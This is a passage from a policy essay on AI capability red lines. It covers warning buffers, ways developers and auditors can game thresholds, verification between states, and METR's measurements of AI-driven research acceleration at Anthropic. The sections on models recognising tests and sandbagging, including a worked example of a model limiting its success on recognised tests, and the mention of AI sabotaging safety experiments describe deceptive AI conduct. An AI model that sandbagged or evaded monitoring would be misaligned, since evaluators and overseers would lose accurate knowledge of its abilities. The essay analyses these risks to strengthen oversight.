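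In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz concluded in February that formal tests were no longer very informative and that Anthropic was relying on general impressions, though he agreed with its decision and thought other companies' systems were worse. In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers also agreed that the model probably falls short of the upper threshold, but they expect this level of testing to be too shallow for more powerful models.

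### How far below the line to put the alarm

A buffer allows for some of this uncertainty by setting a warning level below the red line. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes keeping Anthropic's two thresholds as red lines and adding levels between them, based on how many of an attacker's obstacles a model removes. Anthropic already makes many of its decisions about models that fall between the two thresholds, as it did with Mythos 5.

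The six-month buffer in the arms control comparison was measured in time. Converting it into units of capability takes a pace of progress and an allowance for error:

buffer = g × (T + A + R) + E

Here g is the fastest plausible pace of progress, T the time between tests, A the time needed to analyse the results, R the time needed to respond, and E an allowance for measurement error and weak elicitation.

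If a red line lies at 200 on a capability index and models gain 1.25 points a month, they gain 7.5 points over the same six months (three between tests, one for analysis and two to respond). Adding an error allowance of 5.5 points gives a buffer of 13 points, so the alarm belongs at 187. If models improve twice as fast, the buffer grows to 20.5 points. At the original pace, monthly testing would reduce the buffer only from 13 points to 10.5, because more frequent tests don't reduce the error allowance. All these inputs are illustrative.

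The formula assumes steady progress, but ability can jump from one model to the next. A developer that tests only finished models needs a buffer at least as large as the biggest jump it expects. In 2025, Anthropic's policy required new tests once a model had four times the effective compute of the last one tested, or after six months of improvements in elicitation, according to the *Claude 4.1 System Card*. Effective compute is the number of training operations, adjusted for gains in efficiency. If efficiency improves sixfold and training runs double in size each year, a developer reaches the fourfold mark in just under seven months, at about the same time as the six-month trigger.

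A small uplift trial leaves almost no room for a buffer. With the 10-person groups described above, the alarm for a 2× line has to be set at about 1.4× to account for measurement error alone. Between Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, the measured uplift rose from 1.32× to 1.82×, a factor of 1.38. Allowing for one more jump of that size would lower the alarm to 1.4 / 1.38, or about 1.0×, where any measured uplift would set it off.

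A developer could instead use automated tests for the alarm and save large human trials for models that set it off. Automated tests take few enough resources to run during training, so they can catch smaller increases in capability. But models already score near the maximum on most current tests, so somebody would have to build harder ones before the alarm could work.

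## How thresholds are gamed, and who can check

Small trials and outdated questions can mislead even testers who want the right answer. Some of the people who produce test scores also have a reason to want a particular result, usually a low score, because the result can delay a product worth billions of dollars.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about money supply targets, observed that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once officials use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

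The regressional variant comes from random error. Suppose the limit on a hacking test is 100 points, and a developer has ten versions of a model whose true score is 102. If the test's random error has a standard deviation of 3 points, each version has about a 25% chance of scoring below 100, and there is about a 95% chance that at least one will. A developer that releases the lowest-scoring version will nearly always pass, even if nobody meant to cheat.

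In the extremal variant, a relationship that holds for ordinary cases fails at the extremes. Among models that score between 20% and 60% on a virology quiz, those with higher scores may well give a novice more help. Above 90%, most of the questions models still miss may be obscure or faulty, so a few extra points mean very little.

The causal variant arises when a measure and a danger are correlated but neither causes the other. Developers with large budgets tend to build bigger models and buy better training data. If legislators capped model size, those developers would still have the better data, and their smaller models could keep getting more dangerous.

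The adversarial variant occurs when someone studies a measure in order to defeat it. A developer could train a model to answer quiz questions about pathogens wrongly while leaving its knowledge intact. Similarly, a company subject to a perplexity limit could deliberately raise its model's score. Penalties can deter only this variant. The other three also happen to honest people, and preventing them requires better measurement.

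### How a developer can lower its score

The developer has the most opportunities to game a threshold, because it usually chooses the test, runs it and picks the date. Even when a change is sensible, it can be hard for outsiders to tell that it wasn't made for convenience. For example, Anthropic replaced its cut-off on critical failures two months before a model beat the old one. It had a scientific reason, but an outsider could not have ruled out a commercial motive.

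Weak elicitation is harder to spot than a badly chosen test, because a strong model tested half-heartedly can get the same score as a weak model tested thoroughly. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5% of attempts. A developer that allows one attempt per task will report 5%. An attacker who can try 50 times, and can tell when an attempt has worked, will succeed about 92% of the time.

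Developers can also test at a favourable time, such as before the last round of reinforcement learning or before engineers connect the model to new tools. If only a public release triggers the test, staff can use a model internally for months first. In its June progress report, METR (2026) found periodic assessments of a whole company more promising than tests at each release. METR had already tried this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks. A shared window makes it harder for any one company to choose a favourable time.

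Finally, a developer can split a system into parts that each stay below the line. Suppose an attack has two stages, and the red line applies to any model that completes both more than half the time. One model succeeds at the first stage 90% of the time and at the second 10% of the time, and another model has these rates reversed. Either model alone completes the attack 9% of the time, but a user who gives each stage to the stronger model succeeds 81% of the time.

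### Evaluators and their clients

An outside evaluator removes some of these opportunities, but has a conflict of interest if the company selects it, pays it or can shut it out. The best evidence on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports that these auditors found 7% of plants above the legal limit for particles in the air, when 59% actually were. In a two-year experiment, the regulator randomly assigned auditors to some plants, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked part of their work. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants they audited cut emissions.

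AI evaluators do not yet work on such terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company, but Anthropic still chooses them. METR has less reason than a paid auditor to please a client, because it doesn't charge companies for its evaluations and, according to its *Updates*, raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

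Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR. The revocation problem seems the most serious, because it would apply to any evaluator without a legal right of access, however scrupulous.

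*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends disclosure of financial relationships, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between auditing and the industry. It also recommends research into ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. Assigning auditors at random, as in Gujarat, would go further, but it requires a pool of auditors who are all good enough, and few people can currently evaluate a frontier model.

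### Models that recognise a test

The model can also distort a result. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports that the evaluator Apollo Research saw the model comment on being tested so often that Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. In March, METR (2026) said the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results of Anthropic's own assessment, which had also missed some minor misbehaviour.

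The problem has persisted in newer models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models' awareness of being tested "may be more prevalent than we believe". According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, OpenAI's November system card for GPT-6.2 Astra described more signs of such awareness than before.

Most of this evidence comes from tests of behaviour, where a model may behave better than usual if it recognises the test. For capability red lines, the concern is that a model may perform worse than it can, which researchers call sandbagging. A model that recognises a test could sandbag, but recognition alone does not show that it did. In its August report, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, but lists the possibility among the limitations.

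Sandbagging could greatly lower a score. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task 60% of the time when it tries, but recognises four out of five tests as tests and deliberately limits its success rate on those to 10%. Testers would measure an average of 20%. If the red line were at 30%, the model would pass, and running more of the same tests would make the testers more confident in the wrong number.

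Evaluators can search a model's written reasoning for signs of deliberate failure. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an AI system reviewed GPT-5's reasoning and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. The review also caught many cases of cheating. METR gained further confidence from OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" about whether the results might be misleading. The review works only while models write down their real reasoning, and the checklist relies on the developer's honesty.

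### How Volkswagen beat the emissions test

European regulators used to measure car emissions in a laboratory, with the car on rollers and following a fixed, published sequence of speeds. Manufacturers had decades of practice with this test and could prepare for it legally, or nearly so, for example by pumping up the tyres. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that new cars in 2001 emitted about 9% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the official test, and that new cars in 2015 emitted 42% more.

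Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected laboratory tests and turned the pollution controls up only while a test was running. On the road, some of the American models emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

Engineers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by putting portable instruments in cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Their results, published in 2014, showed two Volkswagens exceeding the American limit by factors of 5 to 35. The company blamed technical problems for more than a year. In August 2015 an employee disobeyed instructions and told Californian regulators that the cars ran differently during tests. Volkswagen formally admitted it in September, while regulators were refusing to approve its next models until it explained the results.

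The European Union added a road test in 2017, in which traffic, hills and weather vary too much for a manufacturer to program around them easily. A road test is also less exact, so legislators allowed new models to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit, or 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre instead of 80. They lowered this multiple to about 1.4 from 2020. The European Commission gained the power to check cars already on sale and to fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car. Diesel cars approved under the new test have been much cleaner on the road.

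The nearest AI equivalent to a road test would be to judge a model partly by its everyday work, for example by sampling what it does inside the company. Everyday work gives the model fewer signs that it is being tested. But while a car pollutes whenever someone drives it, a model may never be asked for help with a pathogen during ordinary work. Sampling is therefore better for catching misbehaviour than for finding the limit of an unused ability.

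### Countermeasures and what they cost

If a developer might choose a lenient test, officials can require several tests and let any one of them trigger the response. Suppose each test misses a dangerous model 30% of the time and wrongly flags a harmless one 5% of the time. With five independent tests, all five will miss a dangerous model only 0.24% of the time, but at least one will flag a harmless model 23% of the time.

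That calculation fails if the same weak elicitation affects all the tests or if the model detects that they are all tests. The tests should therefore be of different kinds, such as an uplift trial, an automated hacking test and a general capability index. A company has little reason to lower its model's score on the general index.

Tests that developers have not seen are harder to train against. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that about 34% of the tasks in HCAST, which METR uses to measure models, have public solutions that are almost certainly in training data. Having seen the solutions probably raises models' scores, which would tend to cause false alarms at a red line. A developer that wanted a low score could instead use a public test to teach the model to fail.

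The main disadvantage of a secret test is that outsiders can't check it for mistakes. It also becomes less secret each time testers send the questions to a model on the developer's servers. An evaluator could retire a fifth of the questions after each round and publish them so critics could judge their quality, but specialists would have to keep writing replacements. Holding secrets also makes an evaluator worth attacking. METR had two security incidents in 2026, although it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

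Like precautionary activation, placing the burden of proof on the developer removes the incentive for weak elicitation. It can also require the developer to show that its model performed as well as it could during testing. The rule imposes costs on developers of harmless models, especially small developers that cannot afford to produce the evidence. It also requires regulators with the time and skill to find flaws in a long document written to persuade them.

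An anti-avoidance clause could address splitting and timing by treating models that work together as one system and letting officials test the most capable version that staff are using, even if the company doesn't plan to sell it. But most AI products combine several models and tools, so honest developers would often be unsure which combinations count. The Volkswagen case also shows that such a clause is not enough by itself. American and European law already banned software that weakened pollution controls outside the test, but the ban had little effect until somebody measured emissions on the road.

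Whistleblowers can reveal things no test will find, such as a discarded result or an instruction not to try very hard. California's SB 53 forbids developers to punish employees who report a serious danger to the authorities, but it covers only those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices the problem may have no protection. Authorities also have to spend time on mistaken or malicious reports, and some reports will expose trade secrets. A law against dismissal also doesn't protect employees from losing money on their shares if a report delays a release.

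### From published reports to a desk in the office

Most of these countermeasures depend on how much an outsider can see. Anyone can read companies' published reports, but those contain only what the company has noticed and chosen to disclose. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its filters for chemical and biological dangers, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), and anyone relying on its earlier reports would have missed the gap too.

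Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels, which rank audits by how much confidence they justify. At lower levels, auditors mostly examine a particular system and rely on information from the company. The first level matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers. They set the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It requires auditors to have more access to confidential information, rely less on the company's word, and examine the company as a whole. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

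Deeper access means that auditors can examine training records, the allocation of computing power and the model's internal workings, and can interview staff. An auditor who sees only a finished model can measure its score, but one who also sees how the company allocates its computing power might discover a stronger, undisclosed model.

METR's work at Anthropic shows how access has grown. It began with the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and continued with the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which was about Claude Opus 4.6. The latest review is the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Between reviews, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring systems.

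| Published | What METR could use | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Internal documents, written answers, staff interviews | Agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low |
| March 2026 | Unredacted report, answers to more than two dozen questions | Agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but found several supporting claims weak |
| March 2026 | Direct attacks on monitoring systems | Several new vulnerabilities |
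| November 2026 | Private risk report, extensive other internal data | Agreed that the risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold |

METR's assessments have become less reassuring over time, but deeper access may explain only part of the change, because the models also became much more capable. The November review is better evidence that access matters. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic called it plausible that the factor exceeded 2. Readers of the public version would have thought the matter more settled than Anthropic did.

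In October, Anthropic gave six people from METR almost the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors, along with company computers and a place to work, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Under this arrangement, Anthropic has no veto over METR's risk analysis.

A developer can still remove confidential details. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to give its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic did so because the information could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate concern. METR could disclose that its conclusions rested on redacted evidence, and it listed what it could and could not discuss.

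Evaluators also disagree about how to use their access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims and that evaluators try to confirm or refute them. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' current claims about loss of control are too vague for this. She wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, forming their own hypotheses and publishing as much of their evidence as possible. Other experts could then judge the evaluators as well, and companies would find it harder to hire overly friendly evaluators.

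The choice depends on how the capability threshold is worded. An evaluator can refute the claim that "novices do no more than 20 percentage points better with the model". If the threshold is only "significant help", Cotra's approach is more useful, because the evaluator first has to find out what the model does for people.

### METR's October review

On 20 October, METR published a review of what Anthropic's August report says about misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions. It addresses the risk of catastrophe from such behaviour, not a particular capability threshold, but its conclusion depended heavily on what the models could do.

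For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the internal version of the report, and they describe their work as "relatively lightweight". They began before Anthropic offered employee-like access. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments. Even an unused veto is a problem, because readers see only the reviews the company allowed.

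Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026. But their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not that Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had proved effective. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

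An argument that risk is low because models have limited capabilities will stop holding as models improve. Anthropic could use a capability warning level to recognize when it needs a different argument, but only if the tests can detect the capability. If a model hid some of its abilities, the warning would be less reliable, and so would METR's main reason for calling the risk low.

### Audits with deadlines

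So far, evaluators have depended on companies to invite them. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have now agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline implements the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which executives signed in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before they have common standards to apply.

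OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*) thinks this plausibly satisfies the Accord. He praises the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged two months earlier. "Outside auditor" can evidently mean quite different things, and the new standards would be a good place to define it.

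There may also be too few auditors. If all six companies wanted a team as large as METR's at Anthropic, they would need 36 people in total, with skills the companies are also hiring for. Brundage and colleagues warn that the profession has to grow quickly without lowering standards, and suggest a public body to accredit auditors and discipline bad ones. The United States created a similar body for financial auditors after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s.

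From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, according to Morrison Foerster. But developers write their own thresholds, so an auditor could find that a company had fully followed its policy even if the thresholds were far too high. Stelling and colleagues conclude that current frameworks may be better suited to helping companies improve their own practice than to holding them to account, partly because discretionary wording limits what a regulator can verify.

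A year is also a long time between audits. Brundage and colleagues note that some findings can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose combining periodic audits with automated monitoring and with reviews after a major release or a serious incident. A yearly audit is better suited to things that change slowly, such as who can overrule the safety team, than to a model's latest test score.

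The European Union has a stronger legal power. Under the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require the developer to provide access. This prevents a company from choosing its own examiner, but the AI Office still needs enough skilled staff to carry out these evaluations.

### What states could verify about each other

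Hardware would be the easiest thing for governments that distrust each other to check. Satellites can spot large data centres and their power supplies. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so officials could track many of the sales. On-site inspectors could count the chips, but counting would not show what the chips were doing.

Yo Shavit proposed a way to find out in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training, in a form that inspectors could read later. Developers would keep records that explained how the snapshots came about, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips. If a country has N chips, a forbidden training run uses m of them and inspectors examine n, the chance of finding at least one chip from the run is about

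1 − (1 − m/N)<sup>n</sup>

A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 100 days needs about 29,000 chips, as calculated earlier. If a country had a million chips, inspectors who examined 100 of them would have about a 95% chance of catching such a run. If two years of efficiency gains cut the number of chips needed to about 800, that chance would fall to about 8%, and inspectors would have to examine roughly 3,700 chips to get it back to 95%. They would also miss any chips that the country had not declared.

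Capability is much harder to verify. Any government can test a publicly released foreign model, but the most advanced models have usually not been released. If two governments tested such a model jointly, they could record a digital fingerprint of its files, so that inspectors could later confirm that a particular data centre was running the same model. The fingerprint would not rule out a better model elsewhere in the country being inspected. That country could also present a model trained to fail the test.

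Joint testing has its own risk, because a thorough test of a model's ability to attack computer systems would show a rival which attacks the model had learned. Governments would probably want to share only a verdict, but a rival has little reason to trust a verdict without the evidence. A government that has to assume it might be deceived would need something close to the fourth assurance level, which does not exist yet. It could accept less under the arms control idea of adequate verification, if it would still discover a violation in time to respond. Timely discovery may be realistic for a large new data centre, which takes many months to build, but not for a better training method that runs on existing chips.

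## A hard case: AI that automates AI research

Inspectors who can find a large data centre could still miss a better training method, and AI systems now do much of the work that produces such methods. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The employees claimed in their letter that the companies were close to fully automating AI research, and that this would pose serious risks.

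*Measuring AI R&D Automation* describes two worries. Faster progress could bring dangerous abilities sooner, and nobody knows whether defences and safety research would keep pace. People could also lose oversight of the research, since an AI that runs the experiments could sabotage the ones meant to check its safety. Neither worry involves a particular kind of attack, so Anterola and colleagues, who estimate expected harm for cyberattacks, don't try to do so here.

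### No obvious place to stop

Software has helped people write software since the first compilers, which translate a programmer's instructions into machine code. AI's role in AI research has grown in small steps. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff at first copied short snippets from chatbots, then used agents that edited whole files, and now use agents that delegate hours of work to other agents. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few percent at the start of 2025.

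AI has improved much faster at some parts of AI research than at others. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3× in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52× in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4×. But Anthropic still finds large gaps in the models' judgment, such as in choosing which problems matter and noticing that an approach is a dead end. A model can therefore be far better than a person at one part of research and still be unable to do the whole job.

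### The developers' wording

The three largest developers describe the line in several ways in their frameworks. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises Anthropic's wording, which has applied since July 2026.

| | Threshold | What someone would have to measure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Help equal to giving every researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | What researchers achieve with the model, and what they would achieve with such an assistant |
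| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research scientist, or a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Performance on open-ended research, or the size and timing of each improvement |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI makes progress substantially faster than historical rates | The pace of progress, and how much of any change is due to AI |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost | Whether a team's output holds up without its people |
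| Anthropic | Progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI | The present pace, the earlier pace and the cause of the difference |

Comparing a model with a human researcher is the most intuitive approach, but a proper trial would be hard to run. A company would have to give some researchers the model, others a human assistant and others neither, then compare their output over several months. It would struggle to form a control group, because hardly anyone at a frontier company still works as people did in 2024. It would also have to judge the value of research whose importance may not be clear for years.

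OpenAI's test avoids these comparisons by measuring whether a generation of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI gives the step from o1 to o3 as an example of a generation, and four weeks as an example of the shortened time. If that pace had to last 12 weeks to count as sustained, OpenAI would by then have completed three generations, or about 14 months of progress at the 2024 rate. Somebody would also have to decide whether each new model was as big an advance as o3 was over o1.

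### Tasks that are hard to score

On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's time horizon, a measure based on how long tasks take people, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They warned in the full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

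The models continued to improve quickly on tasks with answers that a computer can check, but did worse where success was a matter of judgment. When asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff found useful. They were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit Anthropic's account of where people still have an advantage. They also show why a researcher-equivalence threshold is labor-intensive to test, since experts have to grade the work by hand.

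Even on tasks with clear answers, the human times are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error in those times, as large as the usual difference between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model measured at 40 hours could then have a true horizon of 17 or 92 hours. But the horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all the models equally barely changes the trend. This is a good argument for a threshold based on pace, although ErnestScribbler acknowledges that the doubling time could be wrong too if METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people.

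Benchmark tasks may also differ from real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's horizon with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A threshold stated as a task length would therefore have to specify whose tasks are used to measure it.

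### Testing for a break in the trend

Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum threshold based on the rate of progress, and say it covers all three companies' wording. A tester measures progress, establishes a baseline trend, and then checks whether a new model breaks that trend.

Suppose a company finishes a model every three months, and an evaluator scores each one on a capability index.

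| Month | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 121 | 122 | 126 | 129 | 131 | 136 |

The straight line that best fits these invented scores is

score = 120 + 1.0 × month

so the baseline is one point a month, and the scores typically differ from the line by about a point. The line predicts 138 for a model finished in month 18. A score slightly above that could be chance, and six models don't determine the line exactly. Allowing for both, the 95% prediction interval reaches 3.8 points above the line. A model in month 18 would have to score more than 141.8 to break the trend, and one in month 21 more than 145.2.

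Now suppose the pace doubles just after month 15, when the line is at 135. The next model scores 141, which isn't enough to set off the alarm. The one after that scores 147 and sets it off. By then the company has been moving at double speed for six months and has made as much progress as it would have made in a year at the old rate.

The main objection to measuring the pace of research is that it detects a change late. A test for weapons-related abilities can reveal them before anyone uses them, but a change in pace becomes visible only after AI has sped up the research. If faster research produces AI that is better at research, the pace could rise again while the evaluator is still collecting data.

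Lowering the threshold does not remove the delay, because small changes are harder to detect. If the pace in the example rose to only 1.5 times the baseline, the alarm would take a year to go off. More frequent measurements would help, especially if the evaluator could score unfinished models. The evaluator could also watch for earlier signs, such as the share of research that AI does.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the statistics. Epoch AI estimates that the pace nearly doubled in 2024, so a company that used the two years before that change as its baseline would have been close to a twofold threshold by 2025. A company that used the later period would not reach the threshold until the pace doubled again, to almost four times the original rate.

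Reinforcement learning may explain that first acceleration, so a break in the trend does not prove that AI is automating research. One could reply that faster progress leaves society less time to prepare, whatever the cause. Anthropic's threshold, however, can be met only if AI is plausibly the cause.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR tried to measure such an acceleration from inside Anthropic. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks at the company, until 29 October, doing the work of about 2.5 full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about 15 interviews and studied benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. The team did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models,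 according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

They applied much the same method as in the example to Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, using March 2024 to October 2025 as the baseline.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the baseline |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
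| Including other developers' models | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains. Or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. These explanations imply very different estimates of how much Anthropic has accelerated, and the index alone is not enough to distinguish them.

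Outsiders would also have found the acceleration harder to see from released models alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that those models could be explained by one sudden jump followed by the old pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out. A rate threshold that applied only to released models would therefore leave out some of the best evidence.

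METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for that figure, along with other evidence, so outsiders have to take the estimate largely on trust.

### Crossed, or about to be?

Anthropic's threshold includes a number, but people who have seen much the same evidence disagree about whether the company has reached the threshold. In a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed it with the models it had on 15 July. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the review, thinks Anthropic has crossed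 it. According to Brinsa, one indicator in the private version of Anthropic's August report implied a factor of 1.97.

The gap between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. The threshold's wording is also open to interpretation. If AI causes 80% of an acceleration to 1.9 times the old pace, it contributes 0.72 of the additional 0.9, which alone would bring progress to 1.72 times the old pace. Anthropic would be under the line if AI had to produce the whole doubling, but might be over it if AI only had to be a plausible main cause. The threshold also covers progress that the company expects, so a forecast could count as crossing it.

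Waiting for a clearer number would be risky, because a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger change in the research itself. Cotra supposes that better methods normally provide 60% of progress and growth in computing power the other 40%. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve (2 − 0.4) / 0.6, or about 2.7, times as fast to double overall progress. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, speeding up labour speeds up methods only by the square root of that amount, so labour has to become 2.7², or about 7, times as fast.

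Cotra raises her own estimate to about 10 because new ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Staff at Anthropic have informally reported a factor of about 12. Under the same simple model, a company could pass Anthropic's threshold long before it reached OpenAI's. Speeding up overall progress fivefold, which is roughly OpenAI's Critical level, would require methods to improve (5 − 0.4) / 0.6, or 7.7, times as fast and labour to speed up about 59 times.

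Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes a doubling as strong evidence that full automation is closer than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. Companies may later run short of computing power for experiments. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and thought, though with uncertainty, that the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. The model might therefore have crossed a threshold set on the rate of progress but not one set on automation.

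### Counting the work that AI leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes measures that could reveal a change earlier: how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

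A company can track the share of research work that AI leads every week, without waiting for a new model. But the figure depends on what counts as leading and on the unit of work. Suppose a project has 100 tasks and Claude leads 26 of them. Those 26 might replace 5% of the researchers' hours if they are quick fixes, or 60% if they are long experiments. An outside evaluator would need to classify a sample of the tasks independently, because a company near the threshold could lower its share by naming a person as the lead on more of them.

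Asking researchers how much faster they work is easier but less reliable. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI, though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence that the risk from automated research was very low. METR found that the survey provided little evidence either way because of its small sample, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

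METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly for reasons not in the report. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. The later twofold threshold addresses that danger, whereas a test of whether AI can replace a researcher could miss it.

### What researchers think of a red line

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 people and interviewed 25 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Eleven of those interviewed worked or had worked at frontier companies, nine were at universities, and the other five were at other companies or non-profits. The interviewers defined a red line as a limit that should trigger "a big response by AI developers or governments" if crossed.

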